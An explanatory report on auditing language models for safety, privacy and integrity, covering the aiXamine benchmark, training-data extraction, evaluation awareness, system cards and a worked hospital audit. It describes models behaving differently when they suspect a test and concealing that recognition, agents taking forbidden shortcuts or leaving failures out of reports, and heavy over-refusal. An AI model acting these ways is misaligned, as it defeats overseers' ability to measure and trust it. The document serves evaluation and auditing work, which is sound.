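If a user asks a chatbot for a named woman's home address and the chatbot refuses, it would pass a general safety test. A privacy auditor would also count the refusal as a success, but would still need to find out whether the address is stored in the model's weights, because another prompt might extract it.

Suppose the chatbot gives an address. The reply fails the safety test, whether or not the address is right. The privacy auditor has to check whether the address is hers, and whether the model memorised it, guessed it or looked it up. If it belongs to someone else, the reply is also an integrity failure and may send a stranger to the wrong house. The same prompt can therefore be used for all three kinds of test, but only the safety test can be scored from the reply alone.

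| | General safety test | Privacy audit | Integrity audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester compares the output with | A content policy | Training records, or the norms of the setting | The source, the facts or the log |
| Is there an attacker? | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Who suffers? | The user, or people the user might hurt | The person the data describes | Anyone who relies on the statement, or the person it describes |
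| Can one output show the failure? | Usually | Seldom, without the records | Only next to the source or log |
| Which cases matter most? | The failure rate, and any attack that works reliably | The most exposed people | The error rate, and the most serious errors |
| Does a refusal count as success? | Yes, if the request was harmful | Yes for that query, but not for the weights | No, unless the model didn't know the answer |

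The first row matters most because it determines what access the tester needs. Reviewers can decide whether a chemistry answer breaks a content policy by reading it, though they may disagree, but they can't tell whether a phone number came from a training record just by reading it. Tests of agents that handle personal data fall in between. The tester knows exactly which facts the agent had but, as with a content policy, has to judge which ones it should have shared.

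Integrity failures can also look like good work. Kasneci and Kasneci describe "legitimacy laundering", in which a system cites a real document that does not support its conclusion. The citation makes the answer more convincing, and a reviewer looking for harmful content would have no reason to open the document.

An average failure rate is a poor measure of privacy because leaks expose particular people. If a chatbot gives harmful advice on one prompt in a thousand, the risk is spread across its users, but if a hospital's model can reveal one patient's phone number, that patient remains exposed. Safety testers also care about the worst case when they look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), because one that works reliably can spread to thousands of users.

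### What aiXamine found

aiXamine offers the broadest direct comparison of these properties. Deniz and colleagues ran its 46 tests on 121 models and grouped them into nine scores: hallucination, code security, safety alignment (avoiding harmful content), over-refusal, resistance to jailbreaks, two kinds of robustness to altered text, fairness, and privacy. They then calculated how closely each pair of scores moved together across models, where a correlation of 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all.

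Hallucination and code security scores had a correlation of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.81). More capable models probably know more facts and also write safer code, so this is weak evidence that honesty and secure coding have anything else in common. Privacy's correlations with the other eight scores averaged only 0.13 in absolute value, and six were not statistically significant. The main exception was safety alignment, at 0.38 (0.20 to 0.54).

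Even 0.13 overstates the link, because excluding safety alignment, the other seven correlations average about 0.09. With around 100 models, two unrelated scores would show a correlation of about 0.08 on average, positive or negative, by chance.

The most striking single result concerns two OpenAI models. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 3.8 points above the older GPT-4o, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower. The "GPT-5" in the study was actually GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, so the comparison isn't between a flagship and its successor. The privacy score averages four tests, which give very different pictures:

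| Privacy test | What earns a high score | Can refusing earn it? | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Not giving out email addresses from the Enron collection | Yes | 96.3 | 10.0 |
| ECHR | Not reproducing names, dates and places from human rights cases | Yes | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| PII Awareness | Declining requests for things like bank details | Yes | 98.8 | 97.5 |
| ConfAIde | Judging privacy scenarios as people do | No | 82.7 | 81.4 |
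| Average | | | 91.1 | 69.4 |

The Enron test accounts for about 21.6 of the 21.7 points. On the other three tests, the two models have nearly the same average, 89.4 and 89.1.

The Enron result is doubtful as a measure of memorisation. Many Enron addresses have the form first.last@enron.com, so a model can guess them, and the score has no baseline for guessing. Half of the score comes from prompts that include five examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 91.5 without examples and 2.0 with them. Its weights were the same both times, so the examples must have given it the pattern, made it more willing to answer, or helped it recall addresses it had memorised. Deniz and colleagues could separate these explanations by testing only addresses that don't follow the pattern and by asking for the addresses of invented employees. The practical harm is also small, because Enron collapsed in 2001.

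### Does the low correlation reflect the models or the measure?

Averaging unlike tests can hide a real relationship. Suppose four tests are independent of one another and equally variable, and one of them has a correlation of 0.6 with safety alignment while the other three have none. The average of the four then has a correlation of

0.6 / √4 = 0.3

with safety alignment. A reader who saw only the 0.3 would underestimate the link for that one test and wrongly assume a link for the others.

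Scores also vary much more on some of aiXamine's four tests than on others. Among the 20 top-ranked models, the Enron score ranges from 2 to 96, while the ECHR score ranges only from 78 to 98. Across those models, the Enron score alone correlates at about 0.79 with the whole privacy score. The finding that privacy is nearly unrelated to safety may therefore mostly mean that readiness to complete Enron addresses is nearly unrelated to safety.

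The correlation of 0.38 with safety alignment has a similar weakness, because a model that refuses readily will tend to score well on both. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had the highest safety alignment score, 99.3, but also refused about a third of the harmless prompts in the over-refusal tests. Correlations between the individual tests would show whether refusal explains the link.

Deniz and colleagues also conclude that privacy tends to get worse as models advance, because it fell in five of the seven model families they compared across generations. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least five falls out of seven would happen by chance about 23% of the time. Some of the pairs also differ greatly in size, such as Llama 3.2 3B and a much larger Llama 4 model.

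aiXamine is still good evidence that a high safety score can't stand in for a privacy test. If the low correlation is real, safety scores don't predict privacy. If it comes from a poor measure, nobody has yet shown that they do. The study gives much less support to the stronger claim that privacy and safety are independent properties of models, and it can't rank models by how much personal data they have memorised. It ran almost every prompt once at a temperature of zero, which misses whatever repeated sampling would extract.

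### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how this can bias a result in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. An agent might pass on a patient's diagnosis because the patient is obviously invented.

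Recent studies have found both effects. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that answer questions about robots or control them, and researchers read the models' reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes with such signs and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in half of the episodes, a test would measure an unsafe rate of 31.5%, compared with 39% in real use. But suspicion may not have caused the caution, because the most blatant hazards may both look like tests and be easy to refuse. In one episode, a model's reasoning identified the simulation as a test in which refusing might be correct, but the model went ahead anyway.

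In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

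That may explain a result that otherwise seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment as very tentative. In the experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding an opening line to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The line names an objective as well as a test, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the objective. The models and tasks also differ from those Hsu and Arnesen used.

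Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link a model's stated suspicion of being tested to more refusals and higher safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which stated suspicion had little effect, but also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and acting on it as separate questions. A model that can tell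 a benchmark from a real chat may only be reacting to the benchmark's format.

Auditors can't rule out that a model suspects it is being tested just by searching its replies for signs of suspicion. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects this awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing what they recognise.

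### Which measurements this threatens

Tests of honesty are the most vulnerable to a model recognizing that it is being tested, because they measure what the model chooses to disclose. An agent that suspects an audit of its reporting can mention every failed test in its summary, but leave such failures out for a real user. Tests of whether an agent keeps a secret have the same weakness, particularly if they use fictional patients with names like "Test Patient 7".

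Extraction tests run through a chat window can also underestimate how much a model leaks if the model refuses more often when a prompt looks like a test.

Probabilities computed on known records are much harder for a model to distort. An auditor with the weights gives the model the text that precedes a phone number in a real letter and reads off the probability of each digit. The model produces these probabilities for any text, so the audit doesn't rely on it to report honestly or comply with a request. To lower them only during audits, the model would have to distinguish an audit from an ordinary letter. Canary tests have further protection because they compare planted canaries with controls, and even if random codes look suspicious, both sets look equally suspicious.

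Refusal training can hide memorised numbers in a chat, so the auditor should test the model with plain text rather than a chat prompt. The auditor also can't infer from low probabilities on known records what an agent will do with a file it has just opened.

For the vulnerable tests, an auditor can run the same tasks with no stated purpose, the true purpose and a false one. If the results barely change, suspicion probably matters little. If they change a lot, the auditor should report the range and compare it with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

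### What developers' system cards report

Leading developers now publish a good deal about their models' honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results on factual questions, false premises, invented tool results, missing attachments and statements made under pressure. Anthropic's later cards add tests of whether models disclose failed work, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon gives the share of a model's shortcuts that it did not mention.

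Test results are hard to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that honesty in agentic work is "markedly improved", and also mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". An outside reader can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the model never suspected a test.

For the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model looked for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the card offers little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The honesty results would be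 far too favourable if test awareness had made the model more honest in most of those transcripts, but they could be about right if it had mostly changed the wording of replies.

Privacy needs figures of its own. A refusal rate for requests for personal data resembles aiXamine's PII Awareness test and says little about memorisation. Google's technical report on VaultGemma does give a memorisation rate for random training passages, but VaultGemma is a small open model, and its rate does not carry over to Gemini 4. To be useful to a company choosing a chatbot, a memorisation result should state:

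- the kind of target
- the number of attempts and the sampling settings
- whether refusals and filters were active
- the guessing baseline
- the result for the most exposed records as well as the average.

Even a detailed card is the company's own account. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Such details can matter a great deal. aiXamine, for example, refers to GPT-5 mini as "GPT-5", so readers could mistake the smaller model's results for GPT-5's.

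### The access that outside auditors need

Different measurements need different access, and a chat window is enough for only a few of them.

| Measurement | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Whether a summary matches a document | Queries |
| Whether an agent's report matches its actions | Complete logs that the agent can't edit |
| How often a chatbot reveals training data | Queries, and a way to search the training data |
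| How likely the model is to output a given record | The record and the token probabilities |
| Membership inference on a fine-tuned model | Token probabilities from the versions before and after fine-tuning, and known members and non-members |
| A lower bound on epsilon | The ability to plant canaries before training |

Outside auditors seldom get the deeper kinds of access. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments use only public information and products. Companies that share more usually do so under private contracts, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Access can also lapse. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it.

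Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking ones that the company picked. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Their four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects. Theft of user data falls under information security, but personal data that a model memorised from the web doesn't clearly fit any category. Auditors might not examine it unless they treated it as unintended behaviour.

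Companies have reason to refuse auditors access to a model's weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Auditors have reason to hide their test material too, since a developer who sees it could train on it. In a privacy audit, that material might also include real people's phone numbers.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, propose a way for each side to keep its secrets. It relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

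1. The developer publishes a mock version of the model's interface, and the auditor uses it to write the test code.
2. The enclave starts up and produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running on it.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches software it trusts.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test material, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the code that both sides have approved. Either side can hide parts of its own code, but the hidden parts can use only listed functions that can't send data out.
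6. The auditor receives the overall results, and the enclave shuts down.

Trask and colleagues tried this method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private sets of safety prompts. They tested for harmful content, not privacy, but they also list audits of token probabilities among the evaluations that normally require access to the model's weights. The same method could let an auditor calculate how likely a model is to output each of 10,000 real phone numbers without showing the numbers to the developer or taking a copy of the model.

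Some trust is still necessary, because the guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against a user. In the pilot, Google owned the model and also ran the cloud, so the auditors depended mainly on the chip makers. Auditors would also need evidence that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use, for example by sending the same prompts to both. Even with an enclave, auditors can't use canaries unless the developer agreed to plant them before training.

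### A worked case: a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers staff questions, summarises records and drafts letters, and plans to fine-tune an open model on 60,000 letters about 20,000 patients. In testing, a prototype responds safely to 1,990 of 2,000 harmful prompts (99.5%) and answers nearly all harmless medical questions. Neither result is evidence about whether the assistant will reveal a patient's details or invent a dose.

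Before training, the hospital removes what the model doesn't need. The assistant can look up phone numbers in the records system, so software replaces them in the letters. Staff then read 500 random letters and find that five still contain a phone number, often in a phrase such as "ring her daughter on". That suggests about 600 numbers remain in the full set, though with such a small sample the true figure could be from about 200 to 1,400. A slower second search finds 540 of them. The hospital saves a list of all 540 as test targets, then removes those it can from the letters.

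It then sets aside all the letters about 2,000 randomly chosen patients as a comparison group. It samples by patient because one patient's diagnosis may appear in a dozen letters, and splitting those letters would put the same facts in both the training data and the comparison group. If it trains with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee should also apply to each patient, not each letter.

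The auditor writes 1,000 canary letters about fictional patients, each with a random ten-digit code where a phone number would normally appear. A random half go into the training data. All of them are kept out of the live records system, because a doctor might mistake one for a real patient's letter. The hospital also saves a copy of the model from just before fine-tuning and decides in advance which results would stop the release.

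Before release, the auditor has the weights, so the privacy tests start by measuring the probability the model gives each of the 540 listed numbers after reading the text that preceded it in the original letter. Suppose 537 have a negligible probability, but the other three have probabilities of 20%, 3% and 1%. The average over all 540 is only about 0.04%, which hides the 20% result. That number belongs to a patient's daughter, and the second search had missed 30 other copies of it in forwarded letters. The earlier safety test could not have found the problem because the assistant refuses when someone asks for the number directly.

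The hospital removes the copies and retrains from the saved version. The auditor repeats the whole test, not just those three cases, because a new training run can memorise different records. The auditor also checks the canaries and runs a membership test against the saved version. With 2,000 comparison patients, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to only about two people, so the result is a rough estimate.

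The auditor next tests the whole system with invented patients who have ordinary names and realistic files. A family doctor who asks for a diagnosis should get it, but a receptionist who asks only for an appointment time should not be given the diagnosis too. In another test, a caller who claims to be an insurer presses for information over 20 turns. The auditor runs some tasks with a false stated purpose, such as checking the assistant's grammar, to see whether suspicion of a privacy test changes the results.

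To test faithfulness, the assistant summarises 500 real records, and a judge model flags 60 of the summaries. Doctors confirm errors in 40 of these. They also read 100 of the 440 summaries that the judge passed and find errors in two. The estimated total is then

40 + 440 × 2/100 ≈ 49 summaries, or about 10%

Because the second term is based on only two errors in 100, the true total could be from about 41 to 71 summaries (8–14%). The doctors also grade each error by severity, because a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong appointment time. Finally, the auditor compares the assistant's statements about its actions, such as "I have sent the referral", with the system's log.

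Some failures are too rare to catch reliably before release, so the audit has to continue while the model is in use. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant leaks a private fact in one reply out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of missing the leak. If staff receive 5,000 replies a day, the assistant will leak something about every two days. The hospital needs to keep restricted logs, review a random sample along with any flagged replies, and give patients a way to report a disclosure.

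The audit also has to test whether the people reviewing the assistant's work catch its errors. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when people rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. Doctors who have approved 200 good summaries may barely read the next one. The hospital can measure this in training exercises, outside live care, by putting known errors into summaries and counting how many the doctors catch. Showing the exact passage behind each claim, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend, would make checking faster.

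The hospital should repeat the relevant tests whenever something changes. It should run new extraction and membership tests after the model is trained on new letters, deletion tests after a memory feature is added, and tests of what the assistant sends and to whom after it gets access to another tool, such as email. Earlier results no longer apply once the supplier updates the model, so the contract should require the supplier to announce changes before they take effect.
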